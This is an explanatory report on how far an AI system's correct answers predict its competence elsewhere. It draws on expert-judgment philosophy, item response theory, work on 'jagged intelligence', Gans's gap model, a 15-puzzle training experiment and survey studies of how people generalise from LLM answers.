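# Judging AI Expertise: What Correct Answers Show, and How to Find the Limits of AI Competence

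## What a person's right answers show about their other answers

Judging expertise means estimating how reliable someone will be on questions whose answers the judge cannot check. People often do this with doctors, mechanics, lawyers and teachers, and past record is one of the main things they consider. A patient whose doctor got the last three diagnoses right will probably believe the fourth. In this report, track-record inference means using someone's past answers to estimate how reliable they will be on other questions.

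The problem now also arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in medicine, law, mathematics and programming. Many of their answers are right, including some to questions that most people cannot answer. But AI systems can combine right and wrong answers in ways that people rarely do, so a right answer from an AI system may not support the conclusions that the same answer from a person would. Knowing why the inference works for people helps show where it might fail for AI.

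### What a layperson has to go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who cannot assess a subject can be justified in trusting one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. The problem goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Suppose a stranger in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you cannot assess. Your only useful evidence is about the speaker, so whether you should accept the proposition depends partly on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child.

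Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- The arguments the experts give. A novice can rarely check the premises, but can notice that one side answers every objection and the other side doesn't. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can come from coaching as easily as from mastery.
- Agreement from other experts. This adds something only if those others would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. A disciple who repeats whatever the guru believes adds nothing, and neither does a second disciple.
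- Appraisals by people who know the field, including the degrees and licences they hand out.
- The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
- The experts' past track records.

Goldman thinks the last of these, an expert's track record, may be the best evidence a novice has. Novices can use it even though checking past answers seems to take the expertise they lack, because a question that only experts can answer now may be one that anyone can answer later. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a patient who can't say which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure an ailment can still tell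 whether they got better. A guess would almost never land on the right medicine, so repeated success is good evidence that the doctor has special information and a method for using it.

That last step goes well beyond the record. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice observes old answers and infers a capacity to answer new questions. Goldman extends the inference to trainees, who probably have comparable expertise if the people who trained them have proved theirs in this way. He is modest about how much this helps, since a juror listening to rival expert witnesses cannot go out and collect their track records.

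### One ability, one difficulty

Test designers have a formula for the step from old answers to new ones. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models for scoring exams, and in its two-parameter form it reads:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P(success) is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The person's ability is θ (theta), and the question's difficulty is b, measured on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination is a, and the larger it is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, writes the formula with an extra constant of 1.7 in front of a, which only changes the units.

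The formula assumes that success depends on one general ability of the answerer and one difficulty of the task. We call this assumption the ability model. Each person has a single θ, so an answer to any question changes the estimate of θ and therefore the prediction for every other question.

It follows that missing an easy question is much stronger evidence of low ability than missing a hard one. Take a strong candidate with ability θ = 2, a weak one with θ = −2, and questions with discrimination a = 1. On an easy question (difficulty b = −2), the strong candidate misses 1.8% of the time and the weak one 50%, so the weak candidate is about 28 times as likely to miss it. On a hard question (b = 2), the strong candidate misses 50% of the time and the weak one 98%, so the weak candidate is only about twice as likely to miss it. Under the ability model, then, being unable to add two fractions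 is strong evidence that someone is not a mathematician.

When all the questions on a test are equally discriminating, only the number of right answers affects the estimate of a person's ability. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) uses an invented ten-question test on which a candidate who gets only the five easier questions right has an estimated ability of 0.061. If the candidate misses the very easiest question, the estimate falls to −0.755. It falls to the same value if they instead miss a question of middling difficulty. The estimates are equal because the credit for getting the middling question right exactly cancels the extra penalty for missing the easiest one.

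How believable the pattern looks does change. By the formula, someone of ability 0.061 would miss that easiest question less than 2% of the time. Jian and colleagues therefore treat the miss as an aberration, probably carelessness, and their preferred scoring method raises the candidate's estimate back to 0.056, almost as if the miss had never happened. Test theorists have worried about such slips for decades. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a parameter that allows even the most able person to miss an easy question occasionally. They tried it on four sets of data and found that the students' ability estimates were generally unchanged.

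When a person answers the hard questions correctly but misses an easy one, the miss is most likely a slip, so it seems sensible for the scorer to discount it. But if the candidate would fail that kind of question every time, discounting the miss hides what anyone relying on the candidate most needs to know.

### Two topics

An invented example shows how much the single ability matters. Half of a pool of candidates are experts, who answer correctly 90% of the time on both topic A and topic B. The rest are right 30% of the time on both. Before any testing, a randomly chosen candidate has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, the average of 90% and 30%.

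Now the candidate gets one question on A right. Experts do that three times as often as the others, so the odds that the candidate is an expert rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. The chance of a right answer on B becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, which by coincidence is also 75%. After five right answers on A, the candidate is almost certainly an expert, and the chance of a right answer on B is about 90%. If the first answer on A is wrong instead, the chance that the candidate is an expert falls to one in eight, and the chance of a right answer on B falls to 37.5%.

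A second pool differs from the first only in that expertise on A is independent of expertise on B. Half the candidates are still experts on A and half are experts on B, with the same success rates.

| Result on topic A | Next answer on A, either pool | Next answer on B, shared expertise | Next answer on B, unrelated expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One right | 75% | 75% | 60% |
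| Five right | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| One wrong | 37.5% | 37.5% | 60% |

The second column is the same for both pools, so you can't tell from a candidate's answers on A which pool you are drawing from, no matter how many questions you ask or how well the candidate does. Only people who have seen many candidates tested on both topics can know that. Other pools fall between these two. If 70% of the experts on A were also experts on B, and 30% of the others were, five right answers on A would bring the forecast for B to about 72%.

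### Why it works for people, and how well

Nobody tests a doctor on everything. We can still infer what else a doctor knows from a sample of right answers, because we have collectively seen many doctors and because of how people learn. Children develop along broadly similar lines. Schools teach in sequence and mostly require students to pass one course before taking the next, so a person who can do integrals has almost certainly learned long division. Medical examiners also test only a sample, but everyone with a licence has been through similar training that covers the syllabus. Goldman relies on this when he counts credentials as evidence, because he assumes that the certifiers checked for the methods and facts their field considers fundamental.

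The third assumption is that people's abilities are correlated even when no course teaches them together, so someone who is quick at one kind of problem tends to be quick at others. All three assumptions are about people, and they are only roughly true.

From the 1960s, medical educators tried to measure clinical reasoning as a general skill by giving learners simulated patients on paper and scoring each decision. In *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) report that a learner's scores on different patient problems correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Educators call this content specificity. It occurs within medical disciplines too. *Clinical Reasoning*, a paper on how to teach the subject, reports little consistency in performance even between problems with the same diagnosis.

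Those numbers are low. In the first invented pool, single answers on A and B correlate at 0.375. If the correlation were 0.15 instead, one right answer on A would raise the forecast for B from 60% to 66%, not to 75%. Even for human doctors, then, one good diagnosis is not enough to conclude that the next will be good.

The remedy, as van der Vleuten and Schuwirth recommend, is to sample widely. Test designers use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the effect of lengthening a test. It implies that if single cases correlate at 0.15, a learner's average over ten cases will correlate at about 0.64 with their average over ten others. With forty cases in each set, the correlation is about 0.88. A long and varied record can therefore be informative about a person even when each item in it is almost uninformative on its own. The formula assumes that both sets of cases come from the same pool.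 The ability model assumes a single underlying trait, a condition that Harris writes is "seldom, if ever, met in realistic testing situations". Testers use the model anyway because, for many purposes with human candidates, it comes close enough.

### Jagged intelligence

On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the term "jagged intelligence" for what he saw as AI's departure from this human pattern. He described language models that solved complex mathematical problems but got wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. ChatGPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, he wrote, much knowledge and problem-solving ability is "highly correlated" and improves together from birth to adulthood. He offered no data for that, and the medical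 results above suggest that it holds better for broad abilities than for single problems.

The adjective was already in circulation. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found that the management scholar Ethan Mollick replied to Karpathy within minutes, pointing to a 2023 paper on an experiment with consultants. Mollick and his co-authors had written there of a "jagged technological frontier": AI does some tasks easily, while others that seem about equally difficult lie beyond it. Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase. Jaggedness has since come to mean a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one. (Why training should produce such a pattern is a question for theory.)

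Karpathy did not think the flaws in his examples were fundamental, and the examples are now dated. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, April 2026) reported that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone, but new ones had appeared. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind. The disappearance of any particular blunder therefore settles little about jaggedness, which is a claim about the overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses and can remain true after the original examples are fixed.

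Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that AI systems' unhumanlike failures had not gone away as the systems progressed. She wrote that in humans "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but that this is not the case for AI.

It is easy to hear two different claims in that, and only one of them is in serious dispute.

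An AI's past answers can help predict its future ones. If a system correctly answers 90 of 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, it will get roughly 90% of further questions from that pool right, give or take about six percentage points. Factories test light bulbs the same way, and the method requires no theory of intelligence. It works only if the system stays the same and had not already met the sampled questions in training. The second condition can fail. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and sharply worse on later ones.

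The other claim is that an LLM's record of right answers predicts its performance on different tasks, as a person's would. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably read a lease, even if the exam didn't cover leases, because people who pass normally have broader legal knowledge and skills. Mitchell points out that tests made for people rely on unstated assumptions like this one, including that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. An LLM's pass on the same exam is evidence that it will do well on more bar-exam questions. How strongly the pass suggests that the LLM can read a lease depends on which pool of candidates the LLM resembles, and five right answers on topic A can't show which pool that is.

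The claims are harder to keep apart in practice because the safe one covers only questions like those already answered, and it can be unclear which questions those are. Harris explains a 47% chance of success on one question by saying that the same person would get 47% right, on average, of 100 questions similar to it. Testers have had a century or so to learn which questions count as similar for human candidates, but for an AI they rely on what looks similar to people. Comparing 9.11 with 9.9, for example, looks to people like a small and easy part of the mathematics that the same systems did well. A user may therefore have a sound record showing that an AI got 90% of questions right and still not know whether tomorrow's question is similar enough for that record to apply.

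## Theory: why an AI's abilities need not go together

Track-record inference works for people because their abilities tend to go together. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we shouldn't expect the same of AI systems. They object to what they call the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less intelligent to more. The usual story of AI progress depends on such a ranking, with "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, below humans, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and superintelligence above it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend an earlier criticism of this story by the philosopher Susan Schneider.

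### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A being can be very good at some goals and hopeless at others, so a full description of its intelligence would be a very long list of separate capacities. Reducing that list to one number requires deciding what counts as a separate capacity and how much each one matters. They think any such decision would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

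They don't think humans can be the standard either. People learn languages easily but find it hard to reason about abstract propositions, and our working memory is tiny. Apes are bad at spelling, but they presumably have general intelligence too.

They call the human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". Familiarity comes in degrees, and a dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's. AI is stranger than either, because it shares neither our biology nor the evolutionary pressures that shaped every animal. They expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine, within a single domain, insight with errors that few people would make.

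They conclude that a bizarre error does not by itself show that a system lacks great general ability, and that an excellent score on one kind of test does not justify believing that its abilities are broad.

### What a silly mistake shows

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2015 that classifiers had not learned the true concepts and had built only a "Potemkin village". But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the errors are blind spots, like human optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that we lack general intelligence.

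That seems right about a single error. Missing an easy question counts heavily against a test-taker under the ability model only because the model allows for just one ability. In the earlier two-topic example, a wrong answer on A did not change the forecast for B when the two kinds of expertise were unrelated. It would lower the forecast from 60% to 51% in the in-between pool, where they partly overlapped. So a silly mistake is some evidence of wider weakness unless the abilities are completely unrelated, but much weaker evidence than it would be about a person.

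If generality means breadth, a system that makes silly mistakes on enough different tasks is less general, however brilliant it is elsewhere. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, makes this kind of argument from failures on simple tasks, including a sliding-tile puzzle. The essay grants that training on these tasks would fix the failures, but argues that if all the models' other training did not generalise to tasks this simple, the architecture may be unable to handle any kind of novel reasoning.

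When a system repeatedly fails at tasks it was never trained on, those failures are evidence about how it will do on other unfamiliar tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the tasks are simple for people, which is no reason to expect them to be simple for an LLM. Even so, a task that a system was never trained on tests whether its training generalises, whether or not people find the task easy.

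Communications of the ACM's *A knockout blow for LLMs* objects on other grounds. It rejects any "AGI" that forgets to carry the one in basic arithmetic, even if humans sometimes forget too, and opposes entrusting global infrastructure to such a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this demand for reliability, because a system can have very broad abilities and still make too many mistakes to run a power grid.

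### What an excellent score shows

Language models can now beat the average person on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say this obviously does not make the models human-level AGI. They write that skill at IQ puzzles correlates, at best, with some wider set of capacities in humans. An AI's high IQ score, like its passing the bar exam, therefore may not show that it has those wider capacities.

However, they overstate the point when they say that nobody can use performance on a small range of tasks as evidence of broad, humanlike capacities. Such performance can still be evidence, even if weak, and how strong it is depends on how closely abilities correlate across AI systems. They partly concede this when they write that a single scale sacrifices a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak".

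The best reply to their whole argument starts from the concession that a general ability can be useful without giving a perfect ranking. Physical fitness is also a mix of things such as stamina, strength and balance, and there is no single correct way to weigh them. We can still sensibly call one person fitter than another, because people who do well on one measure often do well on others.

The arbitrariness of the weights matters a lot when abilities are nearly independent, but fairly little when they are strongly correlated. Suppose that we score many AI systems on ten abilities, on a common scale, and that every pair of abilities correlates at r. Model X averages five of the abilities and Model Y averages the other five. The correlation between their scores is then 5r/(1 + 4r). If r is 0, the two models' scores are unrelated, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel fear. If r is 0.1, the scores correlate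 at 0.36, and if r is 0.5, they correlate at 0.83. Philosophy can't settle how strongly AI systems' abilities correlate, so someone has to measure it.

Even a good general score is a limited guide to any particular ability, though. When r is 0.5, differences between systems in one ability account for only a quarter of the variation in any other. Models X and Y would rank systems in mostly the same order overall, but neither ranking would reliably predict whether the top system can do a user's particular task.

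### Gans's model: known points and the gaps between them

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to expect weak spots, but they don't estimate how often a user will run into one. Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, tries to do this with a deliberately simple mathematical model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

Suppose all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line, following a path called Brownian motion. In the standard version, the difference between the answers to two tasks has an average of zero and a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Answers therefore tend to differ more when tasks are farther apart.

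The AI system has the exact answer at points scattered at random along the line, with an average density of λ (lambda) points per unit of length. Users can't see where these points are.

For a task between two known points, the system's best guess lies on the straight line joining the two known answers. Suppose that the gap between the points has length X and the task is a distance d from the left end. Then the expected squared error is:

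error = d(X − d)/X

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and rises to X/4 in the middle. It averages X/6 over the whole gap, so a gap twice as wide has twice the average error.

When known points have density λ, the average gap between them has length 1/λ. If you average the error within each gap and then average those results over the gaps, you get 1/(6λ).

Users meet a larger average error than this, because wide gaps take up more of the line and a task chosen at random is therefore more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also applies to buses that come at irregular intervals, since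 a passenger is more likely to turn up during a long interval than a short one.

For randomly scattered points, the effect exactly doubles the figure from averaging gap by gap. The nearest known point to the right of a random task is on average 1/λ away, and so is the nearest to the left, so the gap around the task averages 2/λ. One sixth of that is 1/(3λ), which is the result in Gans's paper.

The doubling comes from the irregular spacing. If the known points were evenly spaced, every gap would be the same length and both averages would be 1/(6λ). Gans shows that, in general, the average error users meet is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. CV is 0 for even spacing and 1 for random scatter.

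### Users who know the average, and users who know the spot

Gans then asks when someone should use such a system. In the model, an answer from the AI is worth 1 − error/q to the user, and doing without the AI is worth 0. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch and low when they do serious harm.

A user who knows only the AI's average quality has to use it for everything or for nothing, and should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who knows the quality at each spot can use it only where the error is below q. The table shows both cases, calculated from Gans's formulas for a tolerance of 0.25, before and after the density of known points doubles.

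| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, gap by gap | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Average error on a random task | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Value per task, using the AI for everything | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Value per task, using it only where it is good enough | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Share of tasks where its error exceeds the tolerance | 50% | 22% |

In the first column, a buyer who relied on the gap-by-gap average of 0.17 would think the system was well within tolerance, use it for everything and lose a third of a unit per task. A buyer who knew the true average of 0.33 would reject it. But a buyer who could see where the known points were would use it for about half of their tasks and make a net gain.

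Doubling the density improves every row, but the average error on a random task is still twice the gap-by-gap figure because all the gaps shrink in proportion. The bridge's spans become 1 metre and 4 metres, and a walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. When Gans says that jaggedness survives scaling, he means that this relative unevenness persists. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the share of tasks with too much error falls from 50% to 22% and would keep falling towards zero with more coverage.

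To reduce the unevenness, a developer has to fill the widest gaps. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span cuts the average span under the walker's feet from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span cuts that average only to 6.6. The ordinary average span is 3.3 metres either way, so a developer who watched only that number would have no reason to prefer the first repair.

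In practice, users have to find the gaps by trial and error. Gans points out that someone who stops using the AI for a task after it fails may never find out that a later version does the task well.

### How far to trust the doubling

The factor of two follows from the assumptions, and nobody has measured it in a real system. Two of the assumptions matter most.

Gans assumes that public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) weight every gap almost equally. In support, he points out that GLUE and BIG-bench, two well-known collections of language tests, weight their tasks equally. But this weights the gaps equally only if each task corresponds to one gap, and he gives no evidence that it does. A benchmark that drew its questions at random from real use would not have this bias.

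Gans also puts all tasks on a single line. With more dimensions, the gaps become regions, and a random task is still more likely to fall in a large region than a small one, but he says the exact formula need not hold. There is no agreed way to measure distance between real language tasks, so we can't count the known points or measure the gaps between them.

The later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares the mix of tasks in a benchmark with the mix in a particular organisation. It no longer gives benchmarks' equal weighting of gaps as the explanation. Losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the organisation makes most use of the tasks that the system handles worst. Suppose a system gets 2% of routine letters and 20% of contracts wrong, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each. Its benchmark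 error rate is 11%. A firm whose work is 80% contracts will see an error rate of 16.4%, while a firm whose work is 80% letters will see 5.6%.

This is more believable because it no longer implies that users in general do worse than the benchmark. It is also more useful because an organisation can count its own tasks. Gans recommends that providers report results by task category so that buyers can reweight them.

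Neither version of the model explains why AI weak spots should surprise people. Nothing in the mathematics represents humans, and a person whose knowledge consisted of random points on a line would be just as uneven. The gaps are also an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence that real systems have them. To show that they do, we need some account of what causes the gaps.

### Uneven training data

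The most obvious possible explanation for an AI's uneven abilities is that its training data contains many examples of some tasks and very few of others. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a small demonstration with the 15 puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order.

Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark the end. A sentence starts with the 16 symbols of the scrambled board and continues with the moves that solve it. He generated a million random boards, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and trained a small GPT (the type of model behind ChatGPT) from scratch to continue the sentences.

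He then tested it on 3,000 new random boards. It solved 2,996 with exactly the moves the algorithm would have made and two more with different moves. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move away from finished. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It made these errors with high confidence, giving its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

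The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. According to Bhatia, only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A training set of a million random boards would therefore probably contain none. In Gans's terms the easy boards lie in an enormous gap, but not one that arose by chance scatter. The way Bhatia chose the training boards put it there. (Gans mentions uneven density as a natural extension of his model, and it would produce regions that stay hard even when a system has a lot of coverage overall.)

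A person who solved 2,998 of 3,000 scrambled boards could also finish one that needed a single move, so the ability model fails badly here. More random testing wouldn't have helped much, because another 3,000 random boards would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one within 20 moves of the solution. Bhatia found the failure by deliberately testing boards that people find easy.

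We can conclude only so much about commercial systems from this result. Bhatia's model learned one puzzle from data that almost certainly lacked easy cases. The text that LLMs learn from contains plenty of easy arithmetic and plain facts, so we shouldn't expect LLMs to fail at easy things in general. The demonstration proves that a model can be near-perfect on hard cases while failing completely on easy ones, and that gaps in the data are enough to cause this. It doesn't establish how often this happens in ChatGPT or Claude. That is harder to measure, because no one can sort everything people ask a chatbot by difficulty, the way Bhatia could sort every possible board by its distance from the solution.

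### Input format

Bhatia's puzzle may also show another cause. Every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from finished. So the model had in effect been trained on the last move a million times, and it made that move correctly in nearly every test. It failed when a nearly finished board was written out as 16 symbols at the start of the sentence, instead of being reached at the end of a long list of moves. A person would see these as the same position, but they are different inputs to the model.

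Similar mismatches may explain some of the best-known blunders. LLMs usually receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, so an LLM may not receive the letters of "barrier" one by one. That would make counting the r's harder for an LLM than for a child who can see the word. The altered pictures that Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss are better evidence, because researchers changed the input and the answer changed, while people saw no difference. But those experiments were on image classifiers, and they don't show how many of an LLM's mistakes have the same source.

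### Training on checkable tasks

AI companies now put a lot of effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to right answers. Metz reports that this works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and less well for creative writing or philosophy. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence.

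This could plausibly explain why a model might improve faster at mathematics than at philosophy, but it is a poor explanation for failures within a checkable subject, such as Karpathy's example of comparing 9.11 with 9.9, where the answer is very easy to check. Metz describes how companies train their models but does not report an experiment, so it remains unclear how much of the unevenness comes from this training. Someone could test this by comparing the same model's scores on checkable and uncheckable tasks before and after the training.

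### Limits of the architecture

Some failures might come from the design of the models. Quanta Magazine describes a proof about transformers, the neural networks on which most LLMs are built. It shows that a single-layer transformer, whatever its training, cannot solve problems that require combining several pieces of information if it has fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than the size of the problem's domain. But modern LLMs have scores of layers, and Peng, one of the researchers, said the proof is not easy to extend to them.

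A limit of this kind would matter more to users than a gap in the data, because a developer could not remove it by adding examples. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures* also suggests the architecture may be at fault, but it concedes that training would fix every failure it lists, which a gap in the data would explain just as well. If a blunder disappears after training on that one task, testers can tell the two explanations apart by trying new tasks of the same kind that the training did not include.

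## Experiments on people: what users infer from an AI's successes and failures

An AI's uneven abilities, whatever their cause, mislead only people who don't expect them. Most users see a few answers and use those to decide what other tasks to give the AI. If they reason as they would about a colleague, they are relying on the ability model, which may mislead them. Several teams have run experiments to find out what people infer.

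### How one answer changes what people expect of another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure what they call the human generalization function, the rule by which people revise their belief about one AI answer after seeing another. In their online survey, respondents read a question and estimated the chance that an LLM would answer it correctly. They then saw an LLM's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named a particular LLM, so respondents were judging LLMs in general.

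The 16,347 questions covered 79 tasks. Of these, 57 came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects from law to chemistry, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. In a pilot that paired questions at random, people mostly didn't change their estimates. For example, an LLM's correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of how well it does arithmetic.

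The researchers therefore collected the data in rounds. After each round, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they drew most of the next round from those pairs. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple rule that considered only whether the LLM's answer was right did so 60% of the time.

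Vafa and colleagues then ran BERT on 10,000 random pairs. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 0.32 probability after a right one. These are a fitted model's predictions, although the survey responses show the same tendency. The probabilities also cover any change in the estimate, however small.

Reacting more to errors than to successes can be reasonable, because if you expect someone to succeed, you learn more from a failure than from a success. In the earlier two-topic example with shared expertise, one wrong answer moved the forecast for the other topic further than one right answer did.

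The difficulty of the question seemed to matter too. BERT predicted that people who saw an LLM answer an easy question about colour correctly would probably not change their minds about how it would do on a hard chemistry question. They were more likely to change their minds if it got the easy question wrong. Under the ability model, a person should be judged the same way. One respondent explained an answer by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

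### How a model that knows more can do worse

On an ordinary benchmark, every model answers the same questions, so a model that correctly answers every question its rival does, plus others, can't score lower. Vafa and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed when users choose the questions, and they give an example from mathematics.

Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly but fails all other questions. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails every question on single-variable calculus. A person with B's abilities would be very unusual, because students normally learn single-variable calculus before multivariable calculus. After trying both models, a user correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic and wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics. The user then gives A only arithmetic questions, and A is always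 right. The user gives B questions on all three topics. If the user asks about each topic equally often, B is right two thirds of the time.

This makes B the worse model only for users whom a wrong answer harms more than a right one helps. With 100 questions per topic, A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while B gives 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful.

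Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models. Their proof uses a hypothetical user who gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. This doesn't show how often real users cause a reversal, so the researchers used the survey to study that.

The researchers scored eight LLMs on how well people's beliefs about each LLM matched what it could do. Let b be a user's belief that the LLM will answer a question correctly. The LLM earns b points if its answer is right and α(1 − b) if its answer is wrong, so it scores well when users expect both its successes and its failures. The weight α (alpha) sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the score between 0 and 1.

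A user for whom wrong answers matter α times as much should use the LLM only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1, and 99% when α is 99. These are the scores for four of the eight:

| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
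| Alpaca (7 billion) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion rests on very small differences. At the 99% threshold, all eight LLMs scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and have no margins of error. The beliefs are also estimates, based on BERT's predictions and the survey averages.

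At high thresholds, the score penalises the LLM heavily even for harmless wrong answers. When α is 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions that the LLM got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 then means that the modelled users were, on average, a little over 60% confident in the LLM's wrong answers. A user who requires 99% confidence and has only 60% would not use the LLM for that question, so its wrong answer would do no harm.

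The good score at 50% is also less impressive because GPT-4 could have reached it by being right more often, even if people couldn't tell where it would be right. If a user were 63% confident about every question, with no idea which ones the LLM would get right, an LLM that was right 75% of the time would score 0.75 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.565, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.569.

The individual cases are more convincing. Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a plain arithmetic expression wrong. It also correctly answered a problem about which footballer was playing in which position, but failed a second problem with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that Llama-2 would get the second right.

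### Whether people are better at judging people

MIT's account of this research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), reports that participants predicted other people's answers quite well and LLMs' answers much less well. The evidence seems to be a small study in an appendix to the paper. It covered two tasks, high-school chemistry and logic puzzles about three objects. Fifteen people supplied 300 answers for respondents to judge, and the analysis used 585 pairs of questions.

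When respondents were confident that an answer would be right, they were correct more often about people's answers than about LLMs'. The same was true when they were confident that an answer would be wrong. Respondents' confidence was less clearly related to the actual results for LLMs.

Respondents knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which were which, so they had to use the same rule for both. The result shows that the rule fitted these people better than these LLMs. It can't show whether respondents would have used a better rule for an answer they knew came from an AI.

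In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) told participants they were predicting GPT-4o and asked what it would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose for themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants in a second version of the experiment predicted other people's choices far more accurately. However, most of these problems have no right answer, so the experiment shows that people expect an AI to behave like a person, which is a broader mistake than misjudging its expertise.

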